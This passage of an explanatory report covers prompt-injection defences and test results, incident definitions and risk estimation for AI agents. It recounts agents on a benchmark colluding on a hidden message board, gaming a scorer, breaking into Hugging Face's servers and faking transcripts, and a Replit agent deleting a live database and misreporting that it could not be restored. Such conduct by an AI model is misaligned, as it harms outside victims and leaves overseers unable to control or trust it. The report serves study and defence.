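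*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) draws the same comparison with computer memory. It offers a proof that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible in models that represent instructions and data the same way and do not enforce a separation between them. The proof might not apply to a model with a different architecture, but that model would still have to work out when to answer in French, and no rule based on where text appears in the input can settle that.

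The second premise also proves less than it seems to. A model that predicts text well can learn to tell an instruction from a quotation, and training has made models much better at this. But developers teach this distinction by fine-tuning on simulated injections, so the model has to extrapolate to messages unlike those examples, which is enough to support the third step. OpenAI has reached a similar conclusion. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quotes the company as saying that injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

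David C worries that prompt injection will repeat the history of SQL injection. SQL injection was common in the 2010s, when it led to breaches at Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government, according to The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away*. It became rare only after a decade of such breaches led to better defaults. Companies are now adding language models to most of their products, and many of their developers haven't heard of prompt injection.

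### The confused deputy

David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". The term comes from Hardy (1988). *The Confused Deputy* tells a story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that turns programmers' code into a form the machine can run, had permission to write to files in a system directory because it recorded usage statistics there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

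The compiler had two sources of authority, the company and the user, and no way to specify which one it was using. Hardy considered having it refuse the name of the billing file, but other files in the directory were sensitive too, and refusing the whole directory would have blocked some legitimate requests. He preferred capabilities, which are tokens that both identify a file and give permission to write to it. The compiler would have one for the statistics file, and each user would supply another for the debugging output. A user with no right to change the billing file would have no capability for it.

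This works because separate parts of the compiler's code write statistics and debugging output, so a programmer can attach the right capability to each. A language model has no such separate parts. When it sends an email, the same weights have processed both the user's request and a stranger's message, and nothing reliably records which of them led to the email. David C concludes that designers should assume an attacker can use any tool the model can call.

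### Putting the boundary around the model

A database and an operating system are both outside the program that might make the mistake, and the controls on an AI model can be outside the model too. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that computer security has long built dependable systems from unreliable parts, and that engineers should treat the model as one more. On this view, it doesn't matter much if an attacker can confuse the model, as long as ordinary software decides what the model may do.

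*Bounded Agents* (2026) tested this by inserting the attacker's chosen action directly into an agent's work, as if the prompt injection had already succeeded. It found no data theft in any of four areas of work when limits were enforced outside the model.

The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025. It extends Willison's 2023 proposal, in which a privileged model could use tools but never saw untrusted text, and a quarantined model read that text but had no tools. Debenedetti's team found a gap in Willison's design. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and both Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. If someone has tampered with the notes, the quarantined model might return the wrong address, and the privileged model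 would send the document there even though it never read the notes.

CaMeL handles the request in five steps:

1. The privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of the programming language Python. The program opens the notes, has the quarantined model extract the address and the document's name, fetches the document and emails it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. Text in the notes can't add a step, because the program was complete before anything opened the notes.
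3. The quarantined model returns the two values. The interpreter can insist that the first has the form of an email address.
4. The interpreter attaches tags to each value that record where it came from and who may read it. The address inherits the tags of the notes.
5. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy, such as sending documents only to trusted recipients. If the address is not on the trusted list, it can ask the user.

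AgentDojo is a benchmark of agent tasks involving emails, files and web pages that an attacker may have altered. According to Narisetty and colleagues, an agent protected by CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. No attack of the kinds CaMeL was meant to stop succeeded. The protected agent used nearly three times as many tokens, which users usually pay for.

CaMeL restricts actions but doesn't ensure the data is true, so if the user asks for a summary of the notes, someone who has altered them can still make the summary wrong. The tags also depend on judging correctly at the start what to trust. Narisetty and colleagues point out that a user might paste a stranger's text into a request, and the system would then treat it as the user's own. *PACE* (2026) adds that in some products the planning model also reads descriptions written by outsiders.

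Step 5 has a weakness too, because people tire of approving things. In an Anthropic experiment that Willison recounts, 1,053 paid testers were each asked once during their work to approve a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused. Fewer requests might get more careful answers, and *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) found that tracking where data came from reduced the number of approvals without reducing the number of tasks completed.

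### What restricted agents give up

Other designs are simpler than CaMeL and restrict agents more. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six patterns, all based on the principle that untrusted text an agent has read must not be able to trigger a harmful action. The six include Willison's pair of models and CaMeL's program-writing approach.

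The strictest of the other patterns lets the model choose from a fixed list of actions but never shows it the results. A customer service chatbot could link to a customer's last order, but it couldn't read the order to decide what to do next. A looser pattern has the agent commit to a list of actions before it reads anything untrusted. An assistant asked to email today's schedule to the boss would always email the boss, though a tampered calendar entry could change the message.

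Another pattern suits large collections of files. To find invoices, for example, a separate model reads each file and returns only yes or no, so a malicious file can at most be wrongly counted as an invoice. The last pattern deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer. A car dealer's chatbot could turn a customer's question into a database search and then answer from the search results alone, so the customer's message couldn't make it offer a discount.

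Each pattern limits what passes from the untrusted text to the part of the agent that acts. *Twin Agent* (2026) explains why this often makes agents less useful. The quarantined part has to choose or compress what it passes on, and it may lack the information to predict which detail the next decision will need.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives developers a quicker test. In any one session, an agent should have at most two of three properties:

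- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three should have a person or some other reliable check supervising it. An email assistant that reads messages from strangers, searches the user's inbox and sends replies has all three. To comply with the rule, its developer could limit it to mail from trusted senders, cut off its access to private data, or have the user approve each message to a new recipient. These restrictions leave users with work that many of them wanted the assistant to do. Meta warns that the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes or against users who approve requests without reading them.

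David C suggests a similar rule, taken from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, a model that processes a party's information should have no more privileges than that party. Narisetty and colleagues trace the idea to a classical model of data integrity. The Record reports that the rule's author accepted that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". David C also recommends CaMeL and the design patterns, so he differs from the systems researchers mostly in emphasis. They promise firm limits on what an injected agent can do, while he warns that some products can't work within those limits.

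In June 2026, OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode as an option for ChatGPT customers. It restricts the network requests that could carry data out, but doesn't stop injected text from affecting the answers. The company's security chief, Dane Stuckey, said it was for people at higher risk and not for everyone, since it reduces functionality.

Rules outside the model can also have flaws. Anthropic allowed Claude's browsing tool to open only certain addresses, with an exception for links on pages it had already opened. In July 2026, Ayush Paul showed that this exception could leak a user's name, city and employer. Anthropic has since removed it.

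### How often injection succeeds

Developers now publish success rates for prompt injection. They usually distinguish direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions, from indirect attacks, which arrive in emails, web pages or files. The figures below come from the technology news site VentureBeat, TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, Willison, and *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a report by the German IT firm ctsd.

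| Model (2026) | Test | Attacks that succeeded | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding, 200 attempts | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, one attempt, no safeguards | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, within 200 attempts | 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards | VentureBeat |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct | About 0.05% | TechRepublic |
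| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect | 3.77% | TechRepublic |
| GPT-6 Astra | Indirect | 8.5% | ctsd |
| Claude Opus 5 | Indirect | 4.8% | ctsd |
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Indirect, in Claude Code's auto mode | 0 of 720 | Willison |

Rows from different tests can't be compared. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to injection than its predecessor, though comparing their rows would suggest the opposite. The setting clearly matters, since Opus 4.6 resisted every attempt in one setting and often failed in another. On the graphical interface, a single attempt had a 17.8% chance of success. If attempts had been independent, 200 of them would almost certainly have included a success. The actual chance of success within 200 attempts was 78.6%, which suggests that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others.

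Recent models seem harder to inject. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a benchmark run by Gray Swan, an outside company. About 2,000 people sent 6,000 emails to an assistant built on Opus 4.6, trying to extract a secret, and none succeeded. But people may be weak testers. OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, succeeded against the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of office tasks from the security company PromptArmor, records successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

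The result of 0 in 720 comes from an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. Even if the attempts were independent, the result is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%. It also covers only the 72 scenarios in the test. In August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger described a way past auto mode that he said worked 80% of the time with Opus 5. Willison later agreed that this was not classic injection, because Claude had not followed any malicious instruction.

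Tests with a fixed set of attacks have misled researchers before. Narisetty and colleagues describe twelve published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. When the defences faced attackers who knew how they worked and could adapt, most of the twelve failed more than 90% of the time. Nearly all of them tried to detect injection or make the model resist it.

Designs like CaMeL have had little testing against attacks adapted to them. Narisetty's team ran one such test on Progent, which checks each of an agent's actions against written rules. Progent cut the success rate of ordinary attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack adapted to it did no better, at 2.6%. This result is encouraging, but the test used only one hand-written adapted attack on one small model.

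### Where the difference from ordinary software lies

Prompt injection supports the claim that faults in a model are harder to repair than faults in conventional software. A parameterised query ensures that a database treats a surname as data, but no training yet ensures that a model treats an email the same way. The request for an answer in French shows that this weakness exists even when the sender is honest. Prompt injection still has an attacker, and its victims suffer familiar losses such as stolen files, so it doesn't support the separate claim that AI risk differs from computer security because AI can fail when nobody attacks it.

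The difference is confined to the model. The software around an agent can still enforce least privilege, as an operating system does. A clinic could use this to guarantee that an assistant sends records only to doctors on a list. It can't guarantee that the assistant's summary of a referral letter is right, so a doctor still has to read the letter if the treatment depends on it.

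## When the AI system is the source of the incident

A clinic's security staff have procedures for attacks, such as a malicious email that tricks the clinic's AI assistant into sending patient records to a stranger. But if the assistant sends the records without any such email, there is no attacker to find. The term "control incident", which US agencies adopted in October 2026, covers only this second case.

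### Source and target

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. It defines a control incident as one or more agents taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise limits set by their operator, whether those limits define the task or keep humans in charge. The limits can be implicit, and the incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the organisation. A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one.

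US law defines a cybersecurity incident as an occurrence that jeopardises, without lawful authority, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or an information system, or that violates or threatens to violate the law, security policies or acceptable use policies. NIST, NSA and CISA explain that an AI system is the source of a control incident, while a system or information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. An agent that breaks into another company's computers on its own initiative causes both kinds of incident.

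"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. An agent that obeys a prompt injection is following an attacker's instructions, so the agencies do not treat its actions as the primary cause of a control incident. They take the same view of a model in which someone has deliberately planted a hidden trigger. The distinction is useful because the two events need different responses. After an injection, the security team looks for the attacker's message and blocks the route it took. After a control incident, there is no message to block, and the agent may do the same thing the next time it gets a similar task. Investigators have to check what the agent had read before they can rule out an injection, so it may take a while to establish which kind of incident occurred.

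The two definitions apply to some simple cases as follows:

| Event | Control incident? | Cybersecurity incident? |
|---|---|---|
| An injected email makes an assistant leak files | No, an attacker directed it | Yes |
| An agent finds a password and copies records it was told to leave alone | Yes | Yes |
| An agent makes a large payment that nobody approved | Yes | Not necessarily |
| A chatbot gives a nurse the wrong drug dose | No, it kept to its task | No |

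Whether the payment meets the legal definition of an incident depends partly on the company's security policy. If the policy forbids agents from making payments without approval, the payment violates it and meets the definition, even though no information was at risk.

The wrong dose falls outside both definitions, although it may be the most harmful event in the table. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a NIST presentation given in May, proposed a broader scheme that includes it. The scheme divides AI incidents into those where AI is the object of an attack and those where it is the subject, causing harm through misuse or malfunction. But the second category covers only harm that does not come from a compromise of security. Neither category fits well when an agent breaks into a computer with no attacker directing it, as hundreds of agents did two months later.

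### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could attack software. The benchmark gives each agent a program with a known vulnerability, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do.

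*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines the agents' records for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from advanced AI. It reports that about 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. Many of the agents had impossible tasks because the vulnerability they had to use could not produce the flag. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

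OpenAI had meant the agents to work alone. But they all installed software from the same internal service, and on 8 July an agent with an impossible task found that it could leave messages there in the names of folders, and asked for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how the benchmark generated its flags, so they could have submitted the right answer to any task. They held back because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended vulnerability. They spent days trying to fool this check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not include.

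This effort led agents to attack Hugging Face in search of records of earlier attempts at the benchmark, which might show how the scorer worked. On 10 July, one of them found working Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed on the internet. The next day, agents exploited unknown flaws in the platform's data processing, first to read files and then to run their own code on its servers. About 700 agents took part. OpenAI says in its technical report that they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They took about 17,600 actions in all, most of which failed, according to Fortune (2026). Many of the agents stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not establish, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the following day.

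Wijk and colleagues looked for motives in the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked. Of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 showed interest in the scorer, 89 wanted a solution to their task or records of other attempts, and 21 wanted to help other agents. An agent could have several motives, but learning about the scorer seemed to be the main one for about 60%. These figures are approximate because an AI model classified the motives and the investigators did not have time to check its work closely.

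The agents often recognised that they were exceeding their task. One wrote that the user "only authorizes target server", and another decided to continue because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. A few refused to take part. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a restricted dataset to ask for access, another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get past security). The investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did.

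This was large-scale specification gaming, since the agents tried to get a passing score by any route. It also involved extrapolation, as OpenAI trains some agents to collaborate using tools it provides and believes the unauthorised communication began as a generalisation from that training. Rates of cheating and unauthorised communication had risen during a training run that contributed to the research model.

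### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system, but the company did not know which model was behind it or who was running it. Hugging Face had closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement.

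Fortune reported that OpenAI was unaware of the attack while it was happening. Between 13 and 19 July, agents also broke further into OpenAI's own research systems and gained administrator control of a cluster of machines. A security alert on 19 July prompted an investigation. OpenAI told Hugging Face the next day that its own models were probably responsible, and announced this publicly on 21 July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said in The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* that he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

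There had been warnings for two months. On 8 May, an agent was supposed to complete a spreadsheet from online documents but had no internet access. It tried to break through the software service to reach them and failed. Other agents had succeeded by 26 May. Around that time, an internal team noticed disallowed internet access and an agent using an earlier message board. On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to the service. An alert the next day led staff to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using the service as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop.

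On 4 July, the agents overloaded the service and it went down. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the message board, and resumed testing on 7 July. The company says the leaders handling the outage did not know about the message board or understand its importance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described this as a failure to act on several warnings. Staff had seen the most important facts, but those deciding whether to resume testing had not put them together.

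OpenAI also says that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI did not use such monitoring during these tests. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI improved its monitors using lessons from this incident, so their success on the same records is weaker evidence of how they would handle a different incident.

### Applying the definitions

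The attack was a control incident for OpenAI because the agents exceeded their instructions, which allowed them to exploit only a specific vulnerability in a specific program. For Hugging Face, it was a cybersecurity incident with an outside intruder. The takeover of OpenAI's own cluster was both a control incident and a cybersecurity incident within one company.

The definitions also show how late OpenAI reacted. The spreadsheet agent's failed attempt on 8 May fits the description of a near-miss. The internet access in late May and the administrator access on 26 June look like control incidents, since the agents got past controls, which would mean OpenAI had at least two control incidents before the one that made the news.

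The word "uninstructed" is harder to apply because many agents were acting on assignments from other agents. In one case, an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. The second agent was not the operator, and calling it an adversary would make most of the incident a series of prompt injections, with only the first agents acting uninstructed. The definition refers to "one or more" agents, so it seems better to treat them as a group that acted uninstructed, since nobody outside it gave them instructions.

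### A smaller case at Replit

A single agent doing ordinary work can cause a control incident. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had told the agent to make no more changes without permission, but it deleted his live database, including records on more than 1,200 executives. It then wrongly reported that the deletion could not be reversed, but he recovered the data.

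The agent broke an explicit limit and did significant damage, so this would now count as a control incident. It is debatable whether it was also a cybersecurity incident. The database became unavailable, but Lemkin and Replit had given the agent the access it used, and only Lemkin's instruction made the deletion unauthorised. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would separate development databases from live ones. This is an old precaution against human mistakes, and it works even if nobody knows why the agent ignored its instructions.

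### How agents differ from human insiders

Security specialists already plan for insiders, who are employees or contractors with legitimate access. An insider may steal data, sabotage a system or make an expensive mistake, and measures that keep outsiders out don't prevent this. Organisations therefore limit each person's access, require two people for sensitive actions and keep logs that staff can't alter. An AI agent has the same kind of access and authority as an insider. The agents at OpenAI started with a shared password that the company had given them for installing software, and much of what they did in May required no stolen credentials. The controls for insiders are therefore a good starting point for managing agents.

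The assumptions about motive apply less well to AI systems. An employer may watch employees for debts, resentment or contact with a competitor. The agents were trying to pass a test, as OpenAI wanted them to. A manager looking for signs of disloyalty would have seen only that they were unusually persistent.

Deterrence is also different, because an agent about to finish its run has little to lose, whereas a dishonest employee risks dismissal or prison. Some agents with little computing budget left agreed to experiments that would ruin their own chances of passing, so that other agents could learn how the scorer worked. Threatening to fail agents on a task for cheating made matters worse, because they looked for ways to hide the cheating from the scorer.

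Large human conspiracies are hard to keep secret because any member might report the others. If each of 700 conspirators independently has a 1% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is about 99.9%.

No agent reported the attack. Most of them were copies of one model with the same training, so they were likely to make the same choice and can't be assumed to act independently. Of 533 agents that were already established on the message board, more than 90% quickly joined the attack. A company is very unlikely to hire 533 people who would all readily help with a burglary, but it can easily start 533 copies of a model that would readily help with an attack.

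Agents also work faster than people and don't need rest. The 17,600 actions over the four days from 9 to 13 July average about three a minute, day and night. Fortune quoted Hugging Face's observation that agents let an attacker test more paths and replace failed ones faster. At that rate, agents could take thousands of actions over a weekend, when few staff are on duty.

In some ways agents are easier to manage than employees. A developer can read their written reasoning, test copies of them before giving them access and, with the right controls, stop them all at once. The agents at OpenAI rarely seemed to try to hide from humans, and when they did try to conceal something, it was mostly from the scorer they imagined. Some also wrote that they had no way to report what they had seen. A developer could give agents a reporting channel, but Wijk and colleagues found so few agents considering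 reporting anything that a channel alone might not have changed much.

### Near-misses and severity

The October guidance keeps the familiar incident response stages of preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting. It recommends containment and monitoring suited to agents, and a way to stop them quickly. It also advises organisations to plan on the assumption that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses. Organisations don't usually assume this about employees, most of whom never look for weaknesses.

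Near-misses deserve more attention for the same reason. A burglar who fails to open a door may give up, but a developer may run the same model on thousands of similar tasks. The spreadsheet agent's failed attempt in May did no harm and was useful evidence of what others would try. Recording every such attempt could overwhelm a security team, though. Johnson (2026) reported in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies also had models escape from tests and hack real organisations or websites during the summer. Many of the companies' own researchers thought there could have been hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes.

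Organisations therefore need a way to rank these events. NIST, NSA and CISA ask each organisation to set its own severity criteria and leave a common scale to future work. Ranking the events by harm, as is usual, could be misleading. The administrator access in June would have ranked low because it did no known damage outside OpenAI, yet it showed that the controls had failed badly. A useful scale would score the damage and the operator's loss of control separately.

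Harm also depends on the setting. In its advice on responding to AI incidents, Microsoft points out that inaccurate medical guidance poses a fundamentally different risk from inaccurate trivia, even if both come from the same model. A scale for AI incidents would therefore need scores that can be adjusted for the setting, as CVSS scores can.

### Evidence and investigators

A conventional investigation relies on records of logins, network traffic and file changes. Microsoft notes that AI incidents may instead appear as odd patterns in a model's output, more user complaints, or changed behaviour after an update, and that many organisations don't yet record these signals. Privacy settings can also limit what a company keeps. Even with good records, investigators may narrow down the contributing factors without finding a single defect like the one in OpenSSL's code.

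The Hugging Face investigation had far more evidence than people could read. The message board alone had 1.2 million relevant entries, and there were about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to delegate much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The model made errors that the investigators didn't catch for some time, and it often accepted an agent's own view of what the agent was doing. In one case it summarised a plainly deceptive action without making the deception clear.

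Some of the records were also false. Agents had learned to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another, and at least 96 transcripts contained examples. All the cases the investigators noticed were small, obvious tests, but more skilful attempts would have been harder to spot. A company that wants reliable evidence has to keep its main record somewhere the agents can't reach, as it would for an employee under investigation.

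Hugging Face's staff asked commercial AI models to analyse the attack, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. The company instead used GLM-5.2, a model with public weights that it could run on its own machines, and reconstructed the attack in hours, a job that would usually have taken days. It now advises others to have such a model ready before an incident.

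People also disagree about who should investigate. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log these incidents and have the most serious ones examined for motives, preferably by independent researchers. Critics cited by Johnson object that OpenAI and Anthropic rely too much on a few little-known research groups and ask why they don't use established security firms. OpenAI did use one, CrowdStrike, to check its account of the incident. Both kinds of expertise seem necessary, because a security firm can establish how the agents got in but may have no experience working out why they tried.

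The investigation's independence is a more serious concern. OpenAI decided which dates and questions Wijk and colleagues could investigate, and it could remove non-public information from their report. The investigation did not cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards were. The investigators accepted no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000. They acknowledged that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their decisions in drafting the report. They stand by their conclusions, which were unflattering to OpenAI, but nobody outside the company has examined the full period from May to July on the same terms.

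### Telling the victims and dividing the work

For a week after the attack ended, Hugging Face did not know whom to ask about it. Only OpenAI had the agents' instructions and reasoning, and it had not yet connected the agents with the break-in. The October guidance, which is voluntary, recommends that developers give affected outsiders a way to report incidents to them. It also has separate practices for coordinating with those affected, notifying the government and informing the public.

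Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the agencies' approach leaves victims dangerously exposed. The agencies' guidance is meant for the organisations running the agents. Victims can still follow ordinary guidance on cyber-attacks, and Hugging Face contained this attack in the usual way without knowing its source. But ordinary guidance does not cover how a victim can get an AI developer's transcripts, which may be the only way to learn what the agents copied and where they put it. SANS, a security training organisation, suggests that companies check whether their response plans cover a breach caused by a supplier's internal test, including whom to call, what to request and what they owe their own customers.

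Responsibilities are harder to divide when several companies are involved. OpenAI had trained the models and was running the test, so it could stop the agents, keep the evidence and change the training. In the Replit case, Lemkin saw the damage first, Replit controlled the agent's access to the database, and only the developer of the underlying model could retrain it. If each waits for another to act, the agent keeps running. The user or the company deploying the agent can usually cut off its access fastest, but the developer can more easily find out whether the same fault is affecting other customers.

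NIST has not yet decided how to divide this work. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) summarises Internal Report 8621, on a meeting in May that drew more than 400 participants. The report covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. Its list of future work includes clearer responsibilities for developers, deployers and users, and better evidence collection and information sharing about incidents. NIST plans to update its general guide to cybersecurity incident response. Until it does, a clinic that buys an AI assistant would be wise to agree with the supplier beforehand on who can switch it off at night, who keeps the logs and how soon each must tell the other about a problem.

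## Estimating likelihood and severity without a loss history

Before buying an AI assistant, a clinic would want to know how often it will make dangerous mistakes and how bad the worst ones could be. An insurer could answer the same questions about fires from decades of records. AI assistants have no such records, and developers replace their models too often for any one model to build up a long history. Estimates have to come from other methods, each of which depends on assumptions that may not hold for AI.

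### Counting, worst cases and chains of events

The simplest way to estimate the likelihood of an accident is to count past ones. A motor insurer that received 5,000 claims from 100,000 drivers last year can expect about five claims per 100 similar drivers next year. This works when accidents are common enough to count and conditions stay much the same.

Records of AI accidents are incomplete, and even a complete record would mostly describe models that people no longer use. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop of 22 experts, who worried that developers publicise their successes more than their failures. Incident reports often don't show what the AI contributed, and catalogues of software vulnerabilities seldom record whether AI helped an attacker.

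Security engineers facing an attacker usually reason from the worst case instead. This makes sense because an attacker can deliberately cause a failure that ordinary users would meet once in a million conversations. But worst-case reasoning doesn't show how likely a failure is. Almost any system has a terrible worst case, so a clinic with $10,000 to spend can't use it alone to choose between better backups and a safer chatbot.

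Engineers use a third method for accidents that are too rare to count but have familiar steps. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large-scale attempt to estimate the chance of a nuclear disaster in this way. Suppose a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, the emergency pump then fails one time in 100, and the backup fails one time in ten when the pump has failed. The chance of losing all cooling in a given year is

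1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 1 in a million

Analysts can use this method even if nobody has seen the whole accident. Plant records may supply the first two numbers, and experts can judge the third. But someone must list in advance the ways the system can fail. Jackson and colleagues point out that this is hard for a general-purpose model, because people can use it for almost anything and its wrong answers may look right.

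### What 3,000 clean tests establish

A developer can partly make up for missing records by testing. Suppose a hospital's chatbot answers 3,000 test questions without a dangerous mistake. If its true failure rate is p and the questions are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. Statisticians find the highest rate reasonably compatible with the result by setting this chance to 5%:

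(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.001

The hospital can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is no more than about 1 in 1,000. The true rate could be much lower, or even zero. But if people use the chatbot a million times a day, a failure rate at that upper limit would mean about 1,000 dangerous mistakes daily.

As a rule of thumb, n clean tests rule out failure rates above about 3/n. To show that a service with a million daily uses fails less than once a day, a developer would need about three million clean tests. The developer would need to repeat the tests after retraining the model, because retraining can change any of the answers.

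The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. If the 3,000 questions consist of 30 situations, each worded in 100 ways, the chatbot may get every version of a situation right for the same reason. In the extreme case, the hospital has in effect run only 30 tests, and the highest plausible failure rate is almost 10%. If the 720 failed injection attempts against Claude's auto mode count as only 72 tests, one for each scenario, the highest plausible success rate is about 4% instead of 0.4%.

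An even more important assumption is that real use will resemble the test, because a test can measure a failure rate only for the kinds of input it contains, and extrapolating to other kinds can be misleading. Suppose all 3,000 questions concerned adults, but 2% of real questions concern children, and the chatbot gets one in ten of those dangerously wrong. It would make 2,000 dangerous mistakes in a million uses, twice the supposed maximum. Testing more questions about adults would make the hospital more confident without revealing the problem.

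### Models that recognise a test

A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews work from 2025 showing that leading models, when asked, could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use much better than chance. In another 2025 experiment, researchers changed how often a model acted covertly by adding thoughts about being tested to its written reasoning or removing them. Evaluation awareness distorts risk estimates only if it changes how the model behaves.

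Models can recognize that they are being tested without mentioning it. The UK's AI Security Institute tested two Claude models and asked them afterwards whether they had been in an evaluation. Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and the newer Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%, but the share of tests in which the model raised the subject unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. A developer who had only searched the transcripts for such remarks would have concluded that the newer model recognized tests less often.

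In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) measured how internal activity in six models with public weights differed between prompts that mentioned a real user and prompts that mentioned an evaluator. They then used each model's difference to sort other prompts. Given one real conversation and one test question, the method correctly distinguished them more than 70% of the time in every model, using the best layer. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of evaluation awareness.

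The real conversations and test questions came from different collections, so the method may have detected differences in style or subject as well as awareness of being tested. The evidence that the internal signal matters is stronger. When Heidari and colleagues artificially strengthened the "evaluation" side of it, comments about being tested appeared more often in the models' output. They also report that one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because such comments were so common in its output.

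Suppose a model recognises 45.5% of 3,000 tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 1,635 tests then provide information about its normal behaviour, and the highest plausible failure rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 550. That increase might be tolerable if the recognised tests were a random selection, but they are unlikely to be. A scenario that offers an agent an easy chance to steal money probably looks more artificial than a request to fix a spreadsheet. The model could recognise every theft test and none of the spreadsheet tests, and its good behaviour in the theft tests would then provide no information about whether it normally steals.

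Ordinary products can also behave differently during tests. Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly while being tested, but engineers had written that rule, and investigators could find it in the software. A model can learn a similar rule without anyone intending it. Developers can reduce the problem by building tests from real tasks and by checking how the model behaves after release, although by then a rare failure may already have hurt someone.

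### How red teaming differs from a penetration test

In AI red teaming, people or other AI systems deliberately try to make a model behave badly. The term comes from military exercises in which a red team plays the enemy. A penetration tester looks for a way into a computer system, whereas an AI red team may only need to get the model to produce harmful text, such as a recipe for a poison. The team may then need a chemist to judge whether the recipe would work. When testing an agent, the team may also look for harmful actions that require no break-in, such as making an unapproved payment.

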